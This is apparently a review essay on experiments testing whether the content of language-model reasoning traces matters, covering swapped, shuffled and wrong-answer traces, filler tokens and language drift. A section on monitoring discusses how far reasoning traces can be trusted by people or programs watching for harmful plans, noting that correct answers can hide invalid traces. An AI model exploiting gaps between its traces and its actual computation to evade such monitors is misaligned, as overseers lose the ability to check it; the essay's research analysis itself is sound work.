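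These are single runs, and the paper calls them preliminary. Its printed example of a training trace belongs to a different maze from the prompt above it and runs from the goal to the start. These are probably mistakes made in preparing the appendix. If the training traces did run in that order, the model would need the length of the route before writing its first line, and valid traces would be much weaker evidence that it searches step by step.

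### Different kinds of corruption

Several other studies trained pretrained models on faulty traces, and people often cite them together as evidence that content doesn't matter. They corrupted different things:

| Corruption | Is the trace about the right problem? | Is the final answer right? |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped traces | No | Yes |
| Steps inserted from other problems | Partly or not at all | Yes |
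| Steps shuffled or deleted | Yes | Yes |
| Responses that end in a wrong answer | Yes | No |
| A wrong fact or category in a short trace | Yes, but misleading | Yes |

A model trained on a flawed attempt at the right problem can still learn sound steps and a sensible order of work. A swapped trace comes from a different problem, so it doesn't teach these things for the one in the prompt. Robustness to flawed traces is therefore weak evidence of robustness to swapped ones.

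### Wrong steps and broken structure

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct responses to mathematics problems from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model. Each response has a long section of thoughts, followed by a solution block with a written explanation and the answer. On four mathematics benchmarks, training on the intact responses raised the average score from 54.2 to 66.3 percent. (The paper prints 56.7 as the starting average, but the four scores in that row average 54.2.)

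Some kinds of damage lowered the average only slightly. Deleting every sentence with words such as "wait" or "but" left it at 63.0 percent, and training on the same number of responses with wrong final answers gave 63.1 percent. Replacing half of all digits with random ones gave 64.2 percent, and replacing 70 percent of them gave 62.0 percent. When Li and colleagues replaced every digit, the average fell to 2.7 percent.

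This sudden collapse has a statistical explanation. If 70 percent of the digits are random, the right digit still appears in its place about 37 percent of the time, because a random digit is right one time in ten. Each wrong digit appears only 7 percent of the time, so a model that can tell what the digit should be will still learn that the right one is the most likely. At 100 percent, all ten digits are equally likely, and the model can learn nothing from them. The result shows that a model can recover content from noisy examples, not that content is unimportant.

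Damage to the order and origin of the steps was more harmful. Li and colleagues had another language model divide the thoughts into steps, then shuffled the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from other problems in the training set. They left the solution block alone. The average scores, in percent, were:

| Change to the thoughts | A third of steps | Two thirds | All |
|---|---|---|---|
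| Shuffled | 62.3 | 57.2 | 56.1 |
| Deleted | 62.3 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Replaced from other problems | 63.7 | 52.0 | 44.5 |

The bottom right figure comes from the condition closest to a swap, in which the thoughts are about other problems but the explanation and answer are right for the problem in the prompt. This model scored almost ten points below the model before any fine-tuning. It also scored five points below the model trained with all the thoughts deleted, the nearest equivalent to a solution-only model, and did worse than that model on all four benchmarks. Unrelated traces were therefore worse than none here, although they were far better than none in the from-scratch mazes.

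Replacing steps kept the traces at roughly their original length, and the trained model still wrote long responses with many reflective phrases, so shortness can't explain the damage. The responses referred to earlier steps that didn't exist and included a "Case 2" without a "Case 1". After training on shuffled steps, more than 92 percent of responses opened with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", even though there was nothing yet to reconsider.

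Li and colleagues drew the replacement steps at random from many problems, so the resulting thoughts were incoherent even on their own, unlike a swapped maze trace. The harm could come from this incoherence rather than from irrelevance. They did not test giving each problem a complete, coherent set of thoughts from one other problem, which would have separated the two causes. With fewer than 5,000 examples, the model may also have had too little training to learn to ignore its thoughts.

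The experiments hardly support the view that meaning is irrelevant. According to the paper's subtitle, structure matters and content does not, but structure here includes whether a step follows from the one before it and belongs to the problem being solved. Both depend on what the steps mean.

### Wrong final answers on the right problem

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, compared three sets of training solutions. People wrote the first set. Gemma-2-27B-IT, a larger model from Google, wrote the other two, one with correct final answers and one with wrong ones. For the small model Gemma-2-2B, the best test accuracy during training, in percent, was:

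| Task | Human-written | Model-written, wrong answer | Model-written, correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| Countdown | none | 16 | 36 |

On all three tasks that had human solutions, training on model-written solutions with wrong answers improved accuracy more than training on correct human solutions. Chandra and colleagues explain this partly by style. Text from another language model is easier for the student model to predict, and training on human solutions paraphrased by the larger model raised accuracy from 17 to 20 percent on MATH and from 22 to 28 percent on MBPP. They also found that many solutions with wrong answers contain mostly sound reasoning. Of ten such solutions they read from the larger Gemma model, six had only minor problems, while four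 of ten solutions with correct answers were fundamentally flawed.

A comparison with human solutions can't isolate the effect of correctness, because the style changes too. The solutions in the last two columns come from the same writer, and the correct set scores higher on three of the four tasks. The gap is widest on Countdown, where one wrong operation is enough to miss the target. The Llama and Qwen models tested also scored 16 or 17 points higher on Countdown after training on correct solutions.

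Chandra and colleagues also had the larger model write MATH solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with correct solutions in increasing proportions. Accuracy fell from 23 percent with no flawed solutions to 18 with a quarter, 14 with half, 12 with three quarters and 8 when all were flawed. The model solved 12 percent before this training, so training only on flawed solutions made it worse. Accuracy did not recover when all the solutions were flawed, unlike in the swapped-maze experiments that Stechly and colleagues describe. This may be because the flawed solutions also end in wrong answers, whereas every swapped trace is followed by a correct plan.

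In a larger comparison, *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used the small model Qwen3-4B to write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, then sorted them by final answer into 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect solutions. Four Qwen and Llama models were trained separately on each set. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the models trained only on incorrect solutions reached 97.7 percent of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones, and 94.7 percent of their improvement over the original models. On tests of general knowledge, science and programming, the two groups' averages were mostly within about a point of each other.

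Yu, Liang and colleagues then tested two of the models on the problems they had been trained on. If a model had memorized the wrong answers, its accuracy on these problems should fall. Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy instead rose from about 13 percent to 34.6 percent after training on incorrect solutions, compared with 36.4 percent after training on correct ones. Training on a few hundred problems that a model could already solve also improved its performance on new problems. The researchers conclude that such training mainly teaches a model to work through a problem in steps, using knowledge it already has.

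That conclusion is plausible for models pretrained on a great deal of mathematics. But a wrong final answer is a very mild form of corruption, since a forty-line solution with one slip in the last line counts as incorrect even though nearly all of it is good training text. The incorrect set was also larger and must have drawn more from harder problems, which may have made up for some of the errors. Every incorrect solution still addressed the problem in its prompt.

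*Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on shortening the output of reasoning models, reports a smaller result with the same limits. Training on 1,000 unfiltered traces gave higher accuracy than training on the 421 with correct answers, at 50.0 versus 43.3 percent on one competition and 53.3 versus 33.3 percent on another. However, the unfiltered set was more than twice as large, and each competition has only 30 problems.

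### Incorrect traces in question answering

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, came closer to the design of the maze experiments by pairing correct final answers with wrong traces. Kambhampati also co-wrote the maze paper, which cites this study as a companion with similar results.

The tasks ask a question about a passage in the prompt. In one example, the passage lists Morus Hasratyan's jobs, and the question is where else he worked while he was at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. A correct trace first names the relation between the events ("during"), then quotes the relevant fact, that he worked at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. An incorrect trace names another relation and quotes another fact. After training on incorrect traces, one model cited a job in Lisbon that ended in 1960 and then correctly answered with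 the museum.

The paper covers three datasets: CoTemp, on events that overlap in time; MARCO, made of real search queries; and bAbI, a set of simple reasoning exercises. Final accuracy, in percent, was:

| Dataset and model | No trace | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
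| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Correct traces did better than incorrect ones in four of the table's seven comparisons and worse in three, which supports Bhambri and colleagues' conclusion that correct traces don't necessarily improve answers. The table is much less useful for deciding whether the content of a helpful trace matters, because in five of the seven comparisons the model did better with no trace than with a correct one, and correctness has little chance to make a difference when the trace doesn't help.

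The exception is Qwen3-1.7B on MARCO. Correct traces raised its accuracy by 23 points and incorrect ones by 17, a little like the from-scratch maze result. But its 3.4 percent accuracy without a trace probably reflects some failure in that run or in the format of its answers, since the smaller Llama model scored 33.4 percent on the same data, also without a trace.

The corruption also may not have removed the useful information. Bhambri and colleagues scored how often each model's trace picked out the right fact. On CoTemp, models trained on incorrect traces still did so 57 to 75 percent of the time. On MARCO, they did so more often than models trained on correct traces (52.5 versus 40.6 percent for Qwen, and 43.9 versus 21.4 percent for Llama). Either many of the incorrect training traces contained the right fact, or the scoring accepted traces it should have rejected. The figure fell to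 zero only on bAbI, where the Llama model performed eight points worse when trained on incorrect traces than on correct ones.

Bhambri and colleagues ran a chi-squared test on two models trained on incorrect traces to see whether correct answers go with correct traces. They found no significant relation and conclude that the hypothesis of independence is correct, but failing to find a relation doesn't prove that none exists. The models' training also favored ignoring the traces, because it paired incorrect traces with correct answers. Testing the models trained on correct traces, as the maze experiments did, would have been more informative.

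The second half of the paper is about readability. Bhambri and colleagues fine-tuned models on four kinds of trace for CoTemp: DeepSeek R1's long traces, summaries of those traces, explanations of them, and the two-step correct traces. R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for every model except Qwen3-8B. A hundred people then rated the traces, with 25 people assigned to each kind. On a five-point scale, R1's traces scored between 3.3 and 3.5 for predictability, clarity and faithfulness to the passage, while the two-step traces scored between 4.6 and 4.9. Raters also found R1's traces much more tiring to follow.

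So the most useful traces for training can be the least readable. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), by the same three researchers, reports the same ranking and also concludes that the most beneficial traces need not have semantic structure. The ratings don't support that conclusion. People found R1's traces long and hard to follow, but that doesn't make them meaningless. The traces are about the right question, and the researchers kept only those that led to the right answer.

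### Another problem's trace at test time

All these experiments changed the training data. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) instead changed the trace after training, using three small pretrained models, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained each model on GSM8K in two ways, by fine-tuning on written solutions and by reinforcement learning with a GRPO variant that rewarded only the final answer. They repeated every run with five random seeds.

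They collected 128 responses from each trained model and sorted them into ten groups by length. Then they kept each problem but replaced the model's trace with one it had written for a different problem, taken from the same length group. They did this five times per problem and measured how probable the model's original answer still was.

The probability of the original answer fell in every reported run. For Qwen it fell by 0.84 to 0.92, which left the original answer very unlikely. For Llama after reinforcement learning the drop was 0.59 to 0.69, and for Gemma 0.34 to 0.46. The smallest drop, 0.05, came from an intermediate checkpoint of one Gemma fine-tuning run. The substitute traces were about as long as the originals, so the models used the content of the traces and not just the extra computation that a trace allows.

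This is the strongest evidence so far that pretrained models can depend on the content of a trace, but it is unclear how much of the content matters. A GSM8K solution usually ends by calculating the answer, so a model that only copied the last number would show the same drop. Sullivan and Koller also cut the traces short and found that, for nearly all the models, the answer became more probable as more of the trace was included. This fits both gradual reasoning and copying, since a longer extract is more likely to contain the final result. A better test would be to change one early number and check whether the answer changes with it.

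The experiment also does not contradict the results from swapped maze models, because using their traces would not have helped those models in training. It could help Sullivan and Koller's models, which were trained on traces that matched their problems or were rewarded for answers that followed their own traces. Stechly and colleagues report no such test of Qwen3-8B.

The paper is mainly about language drift, the tendency of a model's traces to depart from ordinary usage. In one example, a groomer charges $100 for a dog, less a 30 percent discount. After reinforcement learning, Llama misdescribed the grooming fee, writing that "the total cost of the dog is $100", then subtracted $30 and correctly answered 70. To measure drift, Sullivan and Koller had other small models guess the answer from part of a trace without seeing the problem. Traces from Llama and Gemma were harder to use after reinforcement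 learning than after fine-tuning. Qwen's were not, probably because it could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after its first answer.

They also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can earn, and infer that better performance may require giving up readable traces. The proof doesn't establish that clear traces reduce accuracy, because its measure of drift covers the answer as well as the trace. By that measure, a model that always gives the right answer with complete certainty has drifted infinitely far, even if its prose is flawless.

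### Monitoring

Stechly and colleagues apply their findings to safety monitoring, in which people or programs read a model's traces for signs of harmful plans. Until there is evidence that traces correspond to the computation inside a model, they write, "it seems unwise to depend on the intermediate tokens", and they recommend checking the model's answers and decisions independently. That is sensible where such checks are possible, but the swap experiments provide only limited support for it. They show that training can produce a model whose traces have nothing to do with its problem, so good answers alone are no reason to trust a trace, but they don't show that this happens when the training traces match their problems. A monitor also doesn't need every trace to be valid to catch some harmful plans. Sullivan and Koller's models clearly depended on their traces, although the dog example shows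 that a trace can affect the answer and still mislead a literal reader. The reinforcement learning results in the maze work are a stronger reason for caution, because after that training more than half of one normal model's correct plans followed invalid traces. Those results concern illegal steps in a maze search, though, and none of these studies measured whether a monitor that reads traces would miss a model's harmful intentions.

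## The same test on grade-school mathematics

In September 2026, Puduppully and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the maze paper, returned to training small transformers from scratch, this time on school arithmetic instead of mazes. Unrelated traces lowered accuracy compared with training without traces, whereas on the Wilson mazes of Stechly and colleagues they had raised it by more than 70 points.

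### How iGSM problems work

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, built a generator of word problems called iGSM. For each problem, it draws a graph of which quantities depend on which, then writes one sentence for each relation, in random order. A problem modelled on Puduppully and colleagues' running example, about animals in a salt marsh, might look like this:

```
The number of each Manatee's Salivary Glands equals the sum of
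    each Salt Marsh's Manatee and each Manatee's Ileum.
The number of each Estuary's Walrus equals 7.
The number of each Salt Marsh's Manatee equals 18.
The number of each Manatee's Ileum equals 3 more than
    each Salt Marsh's Manatee.
How many Organs does Salt Marsh have?
```

The English is odd because the generator fills in templates. No sentence gives the number of organs in a manatee, and the walrus is irrelevant. The model has to learn from other problems that an ileum and salivary glands are organs. It then has to add the two numbers and multiply the total by the number of manatees.

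All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that only the remainder after division by 23 counts. For example, 18 + 21 = 39 becomes 16. This keeps the numbers small, so the difficulty lies in choosing the right quantities and not in the sums. The correct response is:

```
Define Salt Marsh's Manatee as w; so w = 18.
Define Manatee's Ileum as A; so A = 3 + w = 3 + 18 = 21.
Define Manatee's Salivary Glands as k; so k = w + A = 18 + 21 = 16.
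Define Manatee's Organs as R; so R = A + k = 21 + 16 = 14.
Define Salt Marsh's Organs as c; so c = w * R = 18 * 14 = 22.
Answer: 22
```

iGSM measures difficulty by the number of operations, and this trace has five. A sentence that combines three quantities counts as two operations, because the trace has to add them two at a time. Training traces contain only the steps needed to answer the question, and each step uses only quantities defined in earlier steps.

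A program can check such a trace against the graph. It rejects a trace that it cannot parse, that contains an arithmetic error, or that uses a symbol before defining it. It also rejects a step that names a quantity absent from the problem or uses quantities other than those the graph prescribes. In the last step above, `c = A * R` would fail because it multiplies by the number of ilea instead of the number of manatees.

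The checker tests which quantities a step uses but not how the step pairs them. In one printed trace, the model had to multiply the number of each kind of animal by its number of bones, but it multiplied the number of crocodiles by the bones of a lizard and the number of lizards by the bones of a crocodile. The trace passed, although its answer was 22 instead of 20. Puduppully and colleagues examined valid traces with wrong answers at 15 and 20 operations, and nearly all of them had this fault.

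### Swapped traces

The models have 12 layers and 124 million parameters, and use the GPT-2 architecture with a newer way of encoding token positions. Each trained for 100,000 steps on batches of 512 freshly generated problems with up to 15 operations, or about 51 million problems in total. The largest maze training sets had 500,000 mazes, so a lack of variety in the problems is unlikely to explain any failure here.

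Puduppully and colleagues trained a swapped model, as in the maze work. They also trained an operation-matched version, in which each trace comes from another problem with the same number of operations, so longer problems still have longer traces. For the shuffled models, they scrambled the opening part of every trace.

They tested each model on 4,096 problems from the whole training range, and on another 4,096 at each of several fixed levels up to 23 operations. The scores count only the final answer, in percent:

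| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| Swapped, operation-matched | 81.4 | 19.2 | 16.1 | 17.1 |
| None (solution-only) | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| 50% shuffled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
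| 75% shuffled | 83.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 100% shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The answer is 0 in about 15 percent of the problems, because a product is zero whenever one of its factors is. A model that always answered 0 would score about 15 percent. At 20 or more operations, the swapped and solution-only models score 16 to 18 percent, so they have essentially failed and the small gap between them there means little.

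Inside the training range the comparison is more informative, but the 81.7 percent average makes the swapped model look better than it is. Ye and colleagues designed the generator to produce more easy problems than hard ones, and almost half of this test set needs four operations or fewer. Both models solve practically all of those. The differences appear on longer problems, again in percent:

| Operations | Test problems | Swapped | Operation-matched | Solution-only |
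|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 396 | 96.5 | 97.2 | 98.2 |
| 8 | 259 | 66.4 | 67.6 | 84.6 |
| 10 | 194 | 36.6 | 44.3 | 58.2 |
| 12 | 127 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 40.9 |
| 15 | 4,096 | 19.9 | 19.2 | 24.7 |

If every level from 1 to 15 counted equally, the swapped model would average about 63 percent and the solution-only model about 71. The swapped model isn't more accurate at any level. Puduppully and colleagues correctly write in their abstract that swapped traces "retain high in-distribution accuracy", but a model that writes no trace retains more, so the traces don't explain the 81.7 percent.

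Whether the swapped traces did active harm is a little less certain. Puduppully and colleagues treat differences of up to ten points between models as noise, because two normal models trained the same way scored 58.0 and 47.3 percent at 23 operations. Results inside the training range vary much less. The four swapped runs, two of each version, scored between 79.9 and 81.7 percent there, compared with 87.6 percent for the one solution-only run. A second solution-only run would help, but the gaps of 14 to 22 points at 8 and 10 operations suggest that the swapped traces did harm the models' performance.

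Correct traces, however, helped much more. On problems with 15 operations, the normal model solved 98.8 percent and the solution-only model 24.7 percent. The normal model still solved 83.3 percent of problems with 20 operations, more than any problem in training had. The operation-matched model learned from traces of the same lengths as the normal model's but did no better than the ordinary swapped model, so the normal model's advantage must come from the content of its traces.

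In two printed responses, a swapped model answered problems about the number of bones in a shark and the number of animals in an enclosure called Newt Nook. It wrote almost the same three sentences about canned peas and canned broth for both, then gave the correct answers, 11 and 7. The repetition is expected, because during testing the model always wrote the most probable next token, and the most probable foreign trace is much the same for every problem. The model must therefore have computed both answers without help from the text, which is feasible for two or three operations but, judging by the scores, not for fifteen.

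In the maze work, swapped models often did better than normal ones on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that those mazes differed only in the layout of a fixed grid, whereas longer arithmetic problems require more sequential steps.

### Shuffled traces

To make the shuffled traces, Puduppully and colleagues took a given percentage of the sentences at the start of each trace, put all their tokens in random order, and left the rest intact. In the salt marsh example, the 30 percent setting turns the first two sentences into a block that begins "='s Man. 21. w 18; 3 +eum" and leaves the last three unchanged. The names and numbers are still there, but a reader can't tell which number belongs to which quantity.

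The models learned to imitate this, writing a scrambled block and then well-formed sentences, so none of their traces passed the checker. Even so, a model trained with 10 percent of sentences shuffled matched the normal model at every level. With 30 percent shuffled, a model solved 74.9 percent of problems with 15 operations and 43.5 percent of those with 20, far more than the solution-only model. A second run from different random weights scored about five points lower at both levels, still well above the solution-only model.

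These results show that a trace can contain useful computation without being valid. They are weaker evidence on whether the benefit comes from the scrambled part, because most of the trace remains readable. The 30 percent setting scrambles 29 percent of the tokens. The 10 percent setting scrambles 21 percent, because it scrambles whole sentences at a time and many training traces are short.

The scrambled sentences also come from the easiest part of the trace. The first sentence can only define a quantity that doesn't depend on any other, so it usually copies a number from the problem. A model can look that number up again later, so losing one or two such sentences shouldn't hurt its performance much. The natural control would be a model trained with the same sentences deleted. If it did as well, the scrambled block would be contributing nothing.

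The printed traces contain some evidence that the block does contribute. In one problem, the model needed the number of supermarkets on Wall Street, which is 22 + 14 = 13 modulo 23. All three numbers appear in its scrambled block, and the first readable sentence starts from 13. In another, the model took 5 from the block where it needed 19. That error led to a wrong answer, although every later step was arithmetically correct. These are only two examples, but both are consistent with the model using the scrambled block as working notes.

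Heavier shuffling did more harm than leaving out the trace. With every sentence scrambled, accuracy within the training range fell to 66.6 percent, 21 points below the solution-only model. On problems longer than those in training, models trained with 75 percent or more of the sentences shuffled mostly failed to stop writing rather than giving a wrong answer, which explains how they could score below the 15 percent that always answering 0 would get.

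An earlier experiment on iGSM found that some faults in a trace can be useful. In a later part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the researchers inserted mistakes into the training solutions. A sentence might start by naming a quantity that couldn't be computed yet, then give a marker for going back, then the correct step. In the most extreme version, each sentence had a 50 percent chance of starting with such a mistake. Accuracy on problems with 23 operations rose from 78 to 94 percent, although the model saw fewer problems because the total amount of training text stayed the same.

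In the milder versions, the trained models seldom made these mistakes and usually corrected the ones they made. But every mistake in the training text concerned the problem being solved and was marked as a mistake, so the result does not support training on irrelevant traces.

### Correct answers with invalid traces

Puduppully and colleagues ran the checker on the normal model, whose training traces were all valid. On problems with 15 operations, 0.5 percent of its correct answers followed an invalid trace. The share rose to 7.5 percent at 20 operations and 31.6 percent at 23. Unlike the main maze results, theirs include the wrong answers too, which makes it possible to see what changed. In percent of all responses:

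| | 15 operations | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, valid trace | 98.3 | 77.0 | 39.7 |
| Correct answer, invalid trace | 0.5 | 6.3 | 18.3 |
| Wrong answer, valid trace | 0.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Wrong answer, invalid trace | 0.7 | 13.5 | 39.3 |

Invalid traces led to a correct answer 32 percent of the time, both on problems with 20 operations and on problems with 23. Valid traces did so 96 percent of the time at 20 operations and 94 percent at 23. At 23 operations, 58 percent of responses had invalid traces, up from 20 percent at 20 operations, while correct answers became rarer.

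As problems get longer, a correct answer becomes weaker evidence that the trace was valid, as Puduppully and colleagues claim in their main text. They also write that the correlation between validity and correctness drops, but the coefficient calculated from their counts is 0.59 at 15 operations, 0.69 at 20 and 0.62 at 23, which is not a steady decline.

They also sorted the invalid traces that came with correct answers by type of error:

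| First check failed | 15 operations | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not parse | 1 | 54 | 352 |
| Reference, order or repeated definition | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| Arithmetic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong inputs to a step | 19 | 197 | 377 |
| Name not in the problem, or other mismatch | 0 | 3 | 7 |

Finding the errors in the last two rows requires comparing the trace with the problem, because the sentences are well formed and the sums are right. Such errors account for 95 percent of these invalid traces at 15 operations, 78 percent at 20 and 51 percent at 23. On harder problems, a larger share of the errors is visible from the trace alone.

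Puduppully and colleagues examined how 377 traces at 23 operations reached the correct answer despite wrong inputs, following each error through the rest of the calculation. In 234 traces, the wrong quantity happened to have the same value as the right one. In one such example, from another problem, the model added 7 to the number of cells in an owl instead of the number of organs, but both were 0. In another 119 traces, a later step multiplied the wrong value by zero. In 20 traces, the error reached the answer without changing it, and in the other four, the model never used the wrong value again.

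So in 94 percent of these cases the mistake was numerically harmless, and the correct answer still followed from the numbers the model had written. This is quite different from a maze model finding a route that its trace never searched, and it gives no reason to think that the arithmetic model computed its answers outside the trace. It does show that correct answers can hide faulty reasoning. Repeating each problem with the same relations and new numbers would be a good way to expose the faults, because most coincidences involving zero would disappear.

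The rate of 31.6 percent may also be specific to these models. Ye and colleagues, who count a solution as correct only if its steps are valid too, reported 76.8 percent on problems with 23 operations. Puduppully and colleagues used the same recipe but reached only 39.7 percent by that standard, and training for twice as long raised the score only to 41.3 percent. If the two checkers agree, no more than 23 percent of the correct answers from Ye and colleagues' model could have had invalid traces. This share was nevertheless similar in all three of the normal models that Puduppully and colleagues trained, at 29 to 32 percent.

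Puduppully and colleagues suggest that people who monitor AI systems by reading their traces should not assume that traces that are reliable on familiar problems will be reliable on harder ones, even when the training traces were all correct and the model had no incentive to hide anything. They acknowledge that they did not measure whether the traces were faithful or how well a monitor would perform, and that small models trained on synthetic problems are a poor basis for predictions about the most capable systems.

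Models can be trained directly to write valid steps. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million parameters on similar problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied GRPO to problems with 11 to 14. When they rewarded correct steps as well as correct answers, accuracy on problems with 15 to 20 operations rose by 4 to 5 percent. But they also count an answer as correct only if every step is valid. Accuracy would therefore rise in the same way if a model only wrote better traces for problems it could already answer, so the result doesn't establish that valid steps led to more correct answers.

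### Steps that the question doesn't need

Ye and colleagues noticed that their models almost never computed a quantity that the question didn't require, such as the number of walruses in the estuary. They took this as a sign that the model plans its solution before writing it. Puduppully and colleagues point out that the training traces never contained unnecessary steps either. When they trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, only 40 percent of its traces for 15-operation problems had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9 percent for the normal model. Since 38 percent of those problems contain no unnecessary quantities, the model added unnecessary steps to almost every problem that allowed them.

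A model can be expected to imitate its training traces, and this doesn't rule out planning in the normal model. In a second, more revealing test, Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity. In training, the question always asks for the quantity at the end of the chain of calculations, so a model could leave out irrelevant steps just by working towards the end of the chain. In the salt marsh example, a question about salivary glands makes the last two steps unnecessary. For problems generated with 20 operations, the share of correctly answered problems where the model included unnecessary steps rose from 0.4 to 3.7 percent, and from 1.3 to 9.6 percent in a version with more irrelevant sentences. Between 89 and 97 percent of the extra steps belonged to the chain for the original question.

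Puduppully and colleagues conclude that brevity in iGSM depends on how the questions are posed. The extra steps show a habit of working towards the usual end point, but more than 90 percent of the correctly answered problems still had no unnecessary steps after the question changed. A model that only followed the chain to its end would have done far worse. Ye and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the model's internal states and could tell, before it wrote its first step, which quantities it would need. When the model wrote an unnecessary step after a changed question, the classifier had usually marked that quantity as necessary, which suggests that the model had a plan but had planned badly.

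## Why an unrelated trace could help at all

A trace taken from another maze contains no information about the plan. The random shuffle makes the trace T independent of the maze X and its plan P taken together, so

p(P | X, T) = p(P, X) p(T) / [p(X) p(T)] = p(P | X).

Seeing the trace doesn't change the probability of any plan. A model that has learned the swapped data well writes traces the same way for every maze, so the same is true at test time, at least until GRPO training.

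The equation also holds for a correct trace in a loop-free maze. Only one direct route joins the start and the goal there, so the maze already determines the plan and no trace can add information. A correct trace helps by saving work. Its closed cells include the whole route, so someone could nearly read the plan from the trace without seeing the maze. With only a foreign trace, they would have to guess, since p(P | T) = p(P). A foreign trace therefore adds no information and saves none of the search work.

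That leaves two ways an unrelated trace could help. Writing the trace may give the network more computation before the plan begins, or training on it may improve the weights. There are also two results to explain, and an explanation of one may not apply to the other. On Wilson mazes, the swapped model beat the solution-only model by 73 points. On Searchformer-style mazes, swapped models beat normal models by more than 20 points.

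### Room to compute

A transformer passes every token through the same fixed stack of layers. At each layer, a position can attend to the outputs of earlier positions from the layer below. If there is a row of dots between the maze and the plan, each dot adds a position that can attend to the maze and do part of the computation. The position that produces the first move can then attend to all the dots.

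Filler tokens such as the dots let the network do more work in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. A dot is the same token whatever the network has worked out, so a result from the top layer at one dot never reaches the bottom layer at the next. The longest chain of dependent steps from the maze to the first move is therefore still limited by the number of layers. Written results remove this limit. Once an arithmetic model has written `k = 16`, it can start the next step from 16 at the bottom layer.

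Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) put this in terms of complexity theory in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*. Even with a polynomial number of fillers, a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size. Deciding whether a path joins two nodes of a graph is thought to lie outside this class. But this limit concerns graphs of arbitrary size, so it doesn't rule out a network that solves mazes of 30 by 30 cells.

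"Let's Think Dot by Dot" shows that filler tokens, such as dots, can help on a problem called 3SUM. The model gets a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three of them have sums ending in 0 at every digit position. The strings 75, 22 and 13 qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both make 10. With 12 strings of three digits, a small transformer trained from scratch reached 100 percent accuracy with dots before the answer. Without the dots it reached 66 percent, close to chance, despite five times as many training steps.

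But the models learned to use the dots only when they also trained on written solutions made up of sums that the network could compute independently of one another. These solutions replaced the dots in half of the training examples. On slightly longer problems, models trained on dots alone stayed at about 71 percent, no better than models that answered immediately. Written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones did not teach the models to use dots either.

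This makes the gain on Wilson mazes harder to explain by extra positions alone. The swapped model had practically no examples of a trace that matched its maze, so its training resembled the dots-only training that failed. But a 3SUM answer is a single true or false, while a plan gives the network dozens of tokens to learn from, which may be enough for it to learn how to use the extra positions.

Very large pretrained models can benefit from fillers without special training. Earlier models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained nothing from them, but *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found clear gains in two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On small systems of equations, fillers raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31 to 61 percent and Kimi K2's from 18 to 36 percent. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well. On a simpler addition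 task, scrambled numbers or letters helped about ten points less, and fillers placed before the question did not help at all.

Brauer and colleagues also decoded the hidden state at each dot as though the model were about to write a token there, and found the intermediate values of the calculation. They then replaced the hidden states at the dots with those from a similar problem. The other problem's answer rose from about 236th to 15th place among the model's candidates, and the model changed its answer in 35 percent of cases. The hidden states at the dots therefore affected the answer, even though the dots looked the same for every problem.

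The layout of the values fits the limit on depth. With dots, the values appeared in the same order from earlier to later layers as when the model answered immediately, but across more positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues caution that this comparison is a visual summary of one task.

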